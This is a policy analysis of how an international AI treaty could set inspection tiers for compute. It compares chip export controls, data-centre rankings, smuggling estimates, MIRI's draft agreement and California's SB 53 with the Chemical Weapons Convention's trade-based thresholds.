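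| Site | Owner | Listed users | H100-equivalents | Approximate cost | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | $47 billion | 10 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | $31 billion | 14 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | $39 billion | 18 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | $26 billion | 19 days |
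| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | $24 billion | 19 days |
| A cluster of 1,000 H100s | – | – | 1,000 | $25 million (chips only) | 40 years |

The sizes and owners are from Epoch AI's late November 2026 figures, and the users are from an earlier Epoch AI table. The last two columns are calculations that assume each site uses all its chips for one job, though operators can divide a site among many jobs and customers (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026).

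The costs in the table are partly circular, because Epoch AI derives both cost and computing power from a site's electricity supply. But chip prices also suggest that cost rises with computing power. An H100 sells for about $25,000, so a company that buys a thousand times as many pays roughly a thousand times as much. The list of users doesn't depend on the cost model, and it shows a leading AI developer at each of the five largest sites.

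A rule that relaxed scrutiny as trade grew would therefore relax it at these sites first. The chemical treaty's cap on routine visits to a country's Schedule 3 and unlisted plants already works this way. If all 99 data centres were in the United States and the same cap applied, inspectors could make at most eight visits a year, or about one for every 12 sites. The treaty's broad output bands would also hide large differences in size. If the top band for data centres began at 100,000 H100-equivalents, Colossus 2 could report the same band as a site a fourteenth of its size.

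A serious objection to this argument is that heavy commercial use is evidence of safety. Chips that serve customers all day are not training anything, and a company that diverted them would lose income. The same may be true of phosgene that a factory turns straight into plastic, since it can then no longer become a weapon. And since the five big developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, a large installation may well be used to choose advertisements.

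The comparison with phosgene fails because commercial use doesn't consume a chip. An accelerator that serves a customer this afternoon can be used for a training run tonight, and the run might need only 2 per cent of the owner's yearly capacity. Lost income is a restraint, but a weak one for companies that already use about half their compute for research. It would also do little to restrain a government that had decided to train a dangerous model and could take over the data centre.

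The objection is stronger against the claim that trade and danger rise together everywhere. Gaming cards sell in huge numbers but are of little use for frontier training, so they fit the chemical pattern. So do small clusters, which are numerous and individually unimportant, while the dangerous sites are few, much as Schedule 1 facilities are few compared with the plants making unlisted chemicals. Of the three meanings of ubiquity, the number of sites still ranks compute correctly by danger, while money ranks it wrongly. The number of units works only in part, because it separates gaming cards from H100s but not an H100 in a university from one in a very large cluster.

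Unfortunately, money is the measure of legitimate use most likely to influence a negotiation. The chemical thresholds seem to have been partly a concession to industry, and the companies with the most to lose from AI inspections own the largest sites.

The overlap may also grow. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's total tripled, Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 40 per cent within two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If that continues, a smaller share of the world's compute will belong to users unconnected to frontier AI, though growth at that pace would eventually need more money and chips than the industry can supply.

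### How many users could a treaty leave alone?

A treaty could ignore most owners of AI chips because compute is so concentrated. The five largest sites have 28 per cent of the electrical capacity on Epoch AI's list. If all the listed sites together have 46 per cent of the world's compute, these five have roughly an eighth of the world's total.

Covering the other half of the world's compute would take many more sites, but perhaps still a manageable number. If the 99 sites have 46 per cent of the world's AI capacity and the rest uses electricity about as efficiently, the rest comes to about 18 gigawatts. Suppose the treaty set its cut-off at 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Even if every remaining site were exactly that size, there would be about 1,800 of them. If the 99 sites have only 30 per cent of capacity, the bottom of the confidence interval, there would be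 about 3,700. Both numbers are below the 5,072 industrial sites that the OPCW may inspect.

How much a treaty is weakened by exempting everyone below such a line depends on what it forbids. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and by then the model would be badly out of date. Exempting that cluster's owner would do little to weaken a treaty meant to catch the most capable new models. But the same cluster would need only about three days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the superintelligence draft would ban training runs. A 10-megawatt exemption would therefore let through many of the runs that draft is meant to stop.

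Counting by site can also mislead. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else but has none of the five largest sites, because it spreads its chips across many sites. In May 2026 its largest was at Pryor in Oklahoma, with about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, so it counts Google's three sites in and around Omaha separately, although together they had about 380,000 H100-equivalents by June. A company that wanted lighter treatment could spread its chips the same way, and developers are getting better at training across several sites. Adding up all the compute one company controls would catch this, but it would miss a developer that rents from several owners.

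### What the figures leave out

The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Outside researchers now see far more than they did in early 2025, and they see large sites best. Modern AI data centres usually have cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, all visible from above. But Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, and sites under 100 megawatts are easy to overlook.

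Estimates for single sites are also rough. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's electrical capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Its researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size. They had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another, an error that an inspector allowed to read the electricity meter would have avoided.

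Errors in one estimate can also affect the others. Epoch AI works out how much of the world's compute its site list covers by comparing the list with its own estimate of all chips sold. The sales estimate ignores chips that owners have retired and, according to *AI Chip Sales*, covers only the five largest designers. If that estimate were too low, the known sites would appear to hold too large a share.

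The figures also go out of date too quickly for a yearly declaration to keep up. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, more than tripling each year. On 6 November 2026, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's ranking by electrical capacity, with Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 was first at 1,246 megawatts.

Cloud contracts are often secret, so researchers may know how many chips a site has without knowing who uses them. Some cloud companies also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips that the developer may not control. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says a developer's estimated total can change by 10 to 25 per cent depending on who is credited with that compute.

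The uncertainty is greatest for China. One of its larger known sites, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about a twentieth of Colossus 2, but enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in six months. The 5 per cent that Chinese companies own leaves out the compute they rent abroad and any smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its compute, the US government needs "know your customer" rules, which would make sellers of compute check who is buying.

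Smuggled chips add little to the world's AI compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls. Some were older and slower than the H100, but even 100,000 H100s would be only half of one per cent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. That many H100s in one undeclared building could still repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months.

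## What happened when chip export rules made room for commercial products?

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep its most powerful AI chips out of China while still allowing the sale of ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also writes the rules for American companies under the chemical treaty, writes these rules. Its officials have to judge how dangerous a chip is and how much legitimate trade a control would stop, much as negotiators did when they sorted chemicals into the treaty's Schedules. The bureau has changed the limits almost every year, and chip makers have designed new products to stay within them.

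### The first limits, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first limits that October. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it worked on. Multiplying by bits puts different number formats on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

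The second limit was on the speed of a chip's connections. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) explains that the rule covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for chips the rule covered.

Nvidia's A100, then a common data-centre chip, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just above the first limit, and the chip's links ran at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the second limit. Both limits were therefore probably based on the A100. The rule didn't cover gaming cards, because their links were slow, even when their processors exceeded the first limit.

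Nvidia responded within about a month with the A800, which had the A100's processing power but slower links of 400 gigabytes a second, so the company could sell it in China without a licence. The H800 followed, with the same link speed and the full processing power of an H100, more than three times the limit on processing power.

Slower links make a large training run less efficient, but they don't prevent one. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the level at which the superintelligence draft would ban training. DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to cope with the slower links, but Nvidia had given up very little to get under the limit.

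### Density and the data-centre label, 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit in October 2023. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) instead sorted chips by three criteria. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is a new name for the old product of speed and bits. The second, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The third is whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres.

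The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each have slightly more total processing power than one H100, but each is below the 4,800 threshold. Under the new rule, each would need an area of more than 676 square millimetres, most of the area of an H100, to stay out of the strictest category, and large chips are expensive to make.

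The result for sales to China was a system of tiers, with the band limits that Export Compliance Daily reported at the time:

| Power of the chip | Designed or marketed for data centres | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence, normally refused | Advance notice |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused | No chip licence |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice | No chip licence |
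| Anything lower | No chip licence | No chip licence |

A new licence exception let sellers ship without a licence if they notified the government in advance and it raised no objection (Squire Patton Boggs, *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*, 2023). According to Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), the US Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to separate the most powerful data-centre chips from weaker ones that could still train large AI systems.

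Here is how five Nvidia chips came out, with TPP and density calculated from their published specifications:

| Chip | Sold for | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Sale to China from October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,800 | 814 | 19 | Licence, normally refused |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Advance notice |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | No chip licence |
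| L40 | Data centres | 2,896 | 609 | 4.8 | Advance notice |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No chip licence |

The rule's threshold, a TPP of 4,800, fell within the top end of the gaming market. The rule therefore spared some high-end gaming chips, as Baker McKenzie tells clients, and caught high-performing ones, as CSET stresses. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, was about 10 per cent over the threshold. Nvidia then made the RTX 4090 D for Chinese customers by switching off part of the processor, which brought it 2 per cent under. It did the same for the next generation. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, and the Chinese version, the RTX 5090 D, about 4,750.

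The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card, and the L40 use the same chip design. The RTX 4090 D has over 60 per cent more processing power, yet Nvidia could ship it freely but had to give notice before shipping the L40, because the two were meant for different markets.

That label records how the seller intends a chip to be used, but a buyer may use it differently. Nvidia's software licence has barred most data-centre use of its gaming cards since 2017, but the company can't see how customers use them. By late 2023, reporters had found Chinese workshops taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them to fit in servers. Nobody has published a reliable count of these cards. They probably matter little for the largest training runs, since they still lack fast links to each other, but they can run trained models and adapt small ones.

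A treaty that exempted chips "designed or marketed" for gaming would let a manufacturer choose its chips' tier. A physical feature would be a firmer boundary. Interconnect speed, which the bureau had just abandoned, would have identified gaming cards quite well, even though it was a poor limit on data-centre chips because Nvidia could easily slow their interconnects.

### The H20

Nvidia's main response to the 2023 rule was the H20, which it could sell without even notifying the bureau. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. A data-centre chip of its density needed notice at a TPP of 2,400. Chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 also needed notice if their density reached 3.2, but the H20's density was only 2.9 because it has the same area as a full H100.

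A chip maker can disable part of a processor and sell the result to largely the same customers, whereas a chemical company cannot modify phosgene in this way. Any numerical limit on chips therefore gives makers a reason to design a product just below it. Whether that product defeats the limit depends on what the maker had to remove. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing power, but the H20 kept only 15 per cent of it, so for training the 2023 rule worked roughly as officials intended.

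It worked less well for inference because TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often determines how fast a model answers. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's. Officials had allowed the H20 as a weak chip, but it turned out to be good at inference, which reasoning models made more valuable in late 2024.

Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts that the US government stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Meanwhile, Chinese officials summoned the company over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

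### The small-order allowance of 2025

In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to cover the whole world with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost nothing, and everyone else came in between. Most countries in this middle group would each have had an allocation of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies with a special authorisation would have had separate allocations, which did not count against the country's, according to the bureau's guidance.

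The rule exempted small orders to keep ordinary buyers out of this system. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each final recipient, across all shipments. That is about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, worth some $42 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that buyers everywhere except the arms-embargoed countries could use the exemption. The government expected universities, hospitals and research organisations to benefit most.

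An order of 1,700 H100s is small beside Colossus 2, but at 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 days. Small orders did not count against a country's allocation. Thirty companies in one country, each buying its full allowance, would have received 51,000 H100s a year, more than the country's allocation for the whole period. The allowance reset every January, so a buyer could have received 3,400 chips by ordering in December and again a few weeks later.

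This would not matter if the thirty buyers were separate, but a seller sees only its own sales and may not know who owns a customer. Someone would have to total each buyer's purchases from all sellers, then combine the totals for buyers with the same owner. The chemical treaty's exemption for weak mixtures has the same gap, because it also applies regardless of the total. A treaty that exempted small clusters would need a central count that included the exempt ones.

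Because the government never enforced the rule, there is no record of anyone using or abusing the allowance. Nvidia had called the rule "misguided", and governments in the middle group, which included Poland, Switzerland and Israel, resented their ranking. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the rule. The formal repeal came only in November 2026.

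### Licences for the H200

China's access widened again in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell it the H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has the processing power of an H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Officials would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, with a TPP of 15,800 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The policy added the memory limit that the 2023 rule had lacked, but it made a chip with more than three times the original TPP threshold eligible for a licence.

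The rule published in the Federal Register also limits a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The recipient must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

This cap rises with American sales, much as the chemical thresholds are highest for the most widely sold chemicals. If Nvidia sold 400,000 H200s at home, it could send up to 200,000 to China, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. If it sold twice as many at home, the cap would double, although each chip would be no more capable. The condition is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it makes sense as a way to serve American customers first.

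The policy was still in place in November 2026, when Nvidia chose to stop selling AI chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". Nvidia made the decision during a scandal around its chief executive, Jensen Huang. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes the scandal as reopening the debate over whether the controls do enough.

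### Renting instead of buying

Until that month, a Chinese company that could not import H100s could legally rent thousands of them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau confirmed that view in 2014, long before anyone was training large language models.

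The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, largely closed this route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Operators must count computing power across linked data centres, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. They also need a licence if they take on such a customer after the chips arrive. Operators already serving one have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

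This is a better unit for a treaty than the single chip. It measures the compute one user can access, regardless of who owns the hardware, so it would work for rented sites such as Colossus 1.

One of the rule's two large exemptions covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see online. The bureau's reason is that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". This exemption comes closer than any earlier chip rule to the chemical treaty's trade test, because it spares a legitimate use however powerful the chips are. It is also hard to check from outside. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, recommends videos to hundreds of millions of people and also trains large language models, so an operator hosting its work would need job records to tell the two uses apart.

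The other exemption covers American companies. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. A company headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, can receive the chips without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one.

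Sellers have reacted quickly. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies to verify the identity and location of the people using its chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, and expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run their finished models abroad (summarised in AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*).

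### How many restricted chips reached China?

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) sets the two statements side by side.

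Court cases support the second. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) covered a separate investigation that put the trade in the billions.

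SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so that is equivalent to at least a million H100s. Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 was a tenth of that. The two estimates cover different periods and neither comes from an official count, but if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smuggling is no longer negligible. A million H100s would be 5 per cent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, about as much as Chinese companies were then thought to own in total.

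Most of this diversion seems to involve chips that were never exempt, which smugglers bought through third countries and sent on. Redesigns and rentals were legal. Tighter definitions would stop only these legal routes, because preventing smuggling depends on knowing where the chips are.

### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to supply that knowledge. It would require exported advanced chips to have some way to show whether anyone has diverted them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are site inspections, company statements, and signals from the chip.

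A trusted server can estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A round trip to Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion also causes delay. The method doesn't require access to the owner's files, but it doesn't show who is renting the chip or what they are using it for.

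The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not comment. Foster has an interest in the bill, as do its opponents, who fear losing exports, and three of the companies supporting it, which make location technology.

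The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose the method and take up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips back for the day. Rehman admits to having no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the OPCW addresses the same problem by selecting sites at random.

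By early December 2026, senators were considering the bill and two other chip measures for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December. Congress had not yet passed any of them.

### Are the controls worth the lost trade?

Chip makers argue that controls cost American companies the revenue that pays for research and leave the Chinese market to local rivals. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of that market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in about four years, and called the policy a failure. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, expects Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker, to win. If they do, the United States will eventually lose its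 influence over Chinese hardware as well as sales.

Defenders of the controls start with what the chips could be used for. The bureau's November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction, espionage and attacks on computer systems. Defenders can also point to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was.

The smuggling weakens both sides' arguments. It shows that the controls leak badly, but it also suggests that Chinese chips had not yet filled the gap, since people don't pay smugglers for a product when a local one is just as good. Nvidia's argument may prove right in the long run, because the controls give Chinese buyers a strong reason to support domestic suppliers. But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022 and would hardly have stopped if the H100 had remained on sale.

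### Controlling others and controlling oneself

Export rules limit what foreigners may buy, but a treaty would also limit what a country's own companies may do. The American rules provide almost no evidence about domestic limits. They impose some reporting duties on AI developers but don't restrict how many accelerators Amazon or Google may install in the United States. Even abroad, the November rule gives American companies easier terms.

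China supplied about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, and Nvidia repeatedly redesigned its products and lobbied the White House to protect that share. Commercial pressure would be much stronger under an AI treaty, because the treaty would reach the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

A treaty would also take longer to correct than export rules. The bureau took a year to close the interconnect gap, and it stopped H20 exports with a letter to the company. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 22 years to amend its lists for the first time. If a treaty defined its tiers by TPP and density, manufacturers would have a new chip below the thresholds long before the members could meet to change them. A technical body that could adjust the thresholds would help, if governments trusted it to make decisions about products worth tens of billions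 of dollars.

A treaty would make chips easier to trace than American export rules do. American officials trying to trace a chip must rely on sellers, courts and intelligence, because the Chinese government has no reason to help them. A treaty member would have to declare its imports, and an inspectorate could compare the declaration with the exporter's records, as the OPCW does for chemicals. Accelerators have serial numbers, so their records should be easier to match than those for phosgene shipments.

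## What would a tier table using both tests look like?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight AI treaty proposals and finds numerical thresholds in four, all of which measure the amount or speed of computation. None has a threshold for trade.

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Supervises training runs above | Supervises processing speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
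| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOPS (about 100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOPS (about 1,000 H100s) |

The bans' compute limits differ by up to a factor of 1,000. DeepSeek's V3 training run used more than three times the compute allowed under the strictest ban, but only about 1/300 of what the two loosest allow.

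### The strictest draft

The lowest limits are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Their draft restricts both chips and training runs.

Any group of chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility under monitoring. Chips would count as a group if they share a building, work on a job together or are connected across machines by links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Each country would have 120 days to find all such groups on its territory and would then update its register every 90 days.

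Developers could run anything below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. For models that already existed when the agreement started, the ban on further training would begin at 10²³.

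The MIRI team would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early large language model. Its smaller versions could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI therefore sets its compute limits below the level at which it expects danger. The margin also allows for better algorithms, which the team expects to reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year.

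The limits on chips and on runs are meant to work together. MIRI calculates that a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

A lower chip limit would be harder to enforce. The team thinks intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, is unsure about one with 1,000, and expects one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. It calls its numbers best guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that 16 H100s is twice what the book treats as clearly safe.

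### Who would the draft catch?

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many, but some small institutions do. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit if kept in one building, as would a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 system. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. MIRI considers this a modest burden because customers of cloud companies already work that way.

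The rule on training runs would probably bother a university more. A cluster of 500 H100s working at 40 per cent of peak speed reaches 10²² FLOP in about 14 hours. Any research group that wanted the whole machine for a day would need permission from two governments.

The draft could cover even gaming hardware, because its definition of AI chips "may also include" hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. An RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of an H100's processing power, so a shop with 48 of them in one building would pass the limit. A large gaming café might do so by accident, though the MIRI team is right that nobody would with a few old consoles.

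The agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for some legitimate uses, such as self-driving cars, medical technology or safety testing. These exemptions would depend on whether officials think the work is safe, so a product wouldn't qualify just because it had a large market.

### California's revenue test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines computing power with commercial size, though it covers developers rather than chips. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

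All frontier developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. Large developers must also report to the state on risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

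So commercial size adds duties in California but removes them under the CWC. Phosgene is on a light list because it has a large market, whoever makes it. SB 53 instead uses the developer's revenue, which is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance staff but a poor guide to danger. A start-up that spent its investors' money on a model as capable as Google's would have the lighter duties until its own revenue passed $500 million. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which say that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

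The revenue line was partly a concession, as the chemical thresholds seem to have been. According to a California Assembly analysis, the changes legislators made in response to opponents included raising the line from $100 million to $500 million and dropping independent audits. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

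This test would be hard to copy in a treaty. A government's own cluster may have no revenue, so it would be exempt from the heavier duties even if it trained the world's most dangerous model.

### Five imaginary installations

The sites in the following example are invented. The times assume that each site runs all its chips on one job at 40 per cent of peak speed. Danger is high if a site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a day, moderate if within a month, and low otherwise.

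| Site | H100-equivalents | Commercial use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with 50 gaming PCs | 17 | Large | Nearly 5 years | 2,300 years | Low |
| University cluster | 500 | Little | 58 days | 79 years | Low |
| State cluster with no outside customers | 5,000 | None | 6 days | 8 years | Moderate |
| Inference site | 50,000 | Large | 14 hours | 10 months | High |
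| Frontier training campus | 300,000 | Large | 2 hours | 7 weeks | High |

The shop's times are theoretical because its PCs lack fast links. The campus counts as commercial because its owner sells the models it trains there.

A treaty could handle danger and commercial use under one of three rules. The trade discount, which follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, puts compute in Tier 1 if it is highly dangerous and has little or no legitimate use, in Tier 2 if it is at least moderately dangerous and not in large-scale commercial use, and otherwise in Tier 3, the lightest tier. The danger-only rule puts high danger in Tier 1, moderate danger in Tier 2 and low danger in Tier 3. The split rule has no tiers. Under it, danger determines how often inspectors visit, and commercial use limits what they may examine.

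| Site | Trade discount | Danger only | Split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Rare visits, narrow access |
| University cluster | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Rare visits, full access |
| State cluster | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Yearly visits, full access |
| Inference site | Tier 3 | Tier 1 | Monthly visits, narrow access |
| Frontier training campus | Tier 3 | Tier 1 | Monthly visits, narrow access |

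### The trade discount

The trade discount singles out the state cluster, which many people would find sensible. But it puts the frontier campus in the same tier as the gaming shop, although the campus has 60 times the state cluster's capacity. The state could also move its cluster into Tier 3 by renting out half the chips to local companies.

This version makes the rule look better than a faithful copy of the CWC would, because the CWC's Schedules list substances rather than owners. If an AI treaty listed chips in the same way, the state cluster would fall into Tier 3 with the others, since it uses the same accelerators.

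A defender could reply that a light tier only means fewer routine inspections. A banned training run would still be illegal at a Tier 3 site, and another government could still demand a challenge inspection. Commercial sites also have many more potential witnesses than secret state facilities do, such as engineers who change jobs and customers who notice when their service slows down.

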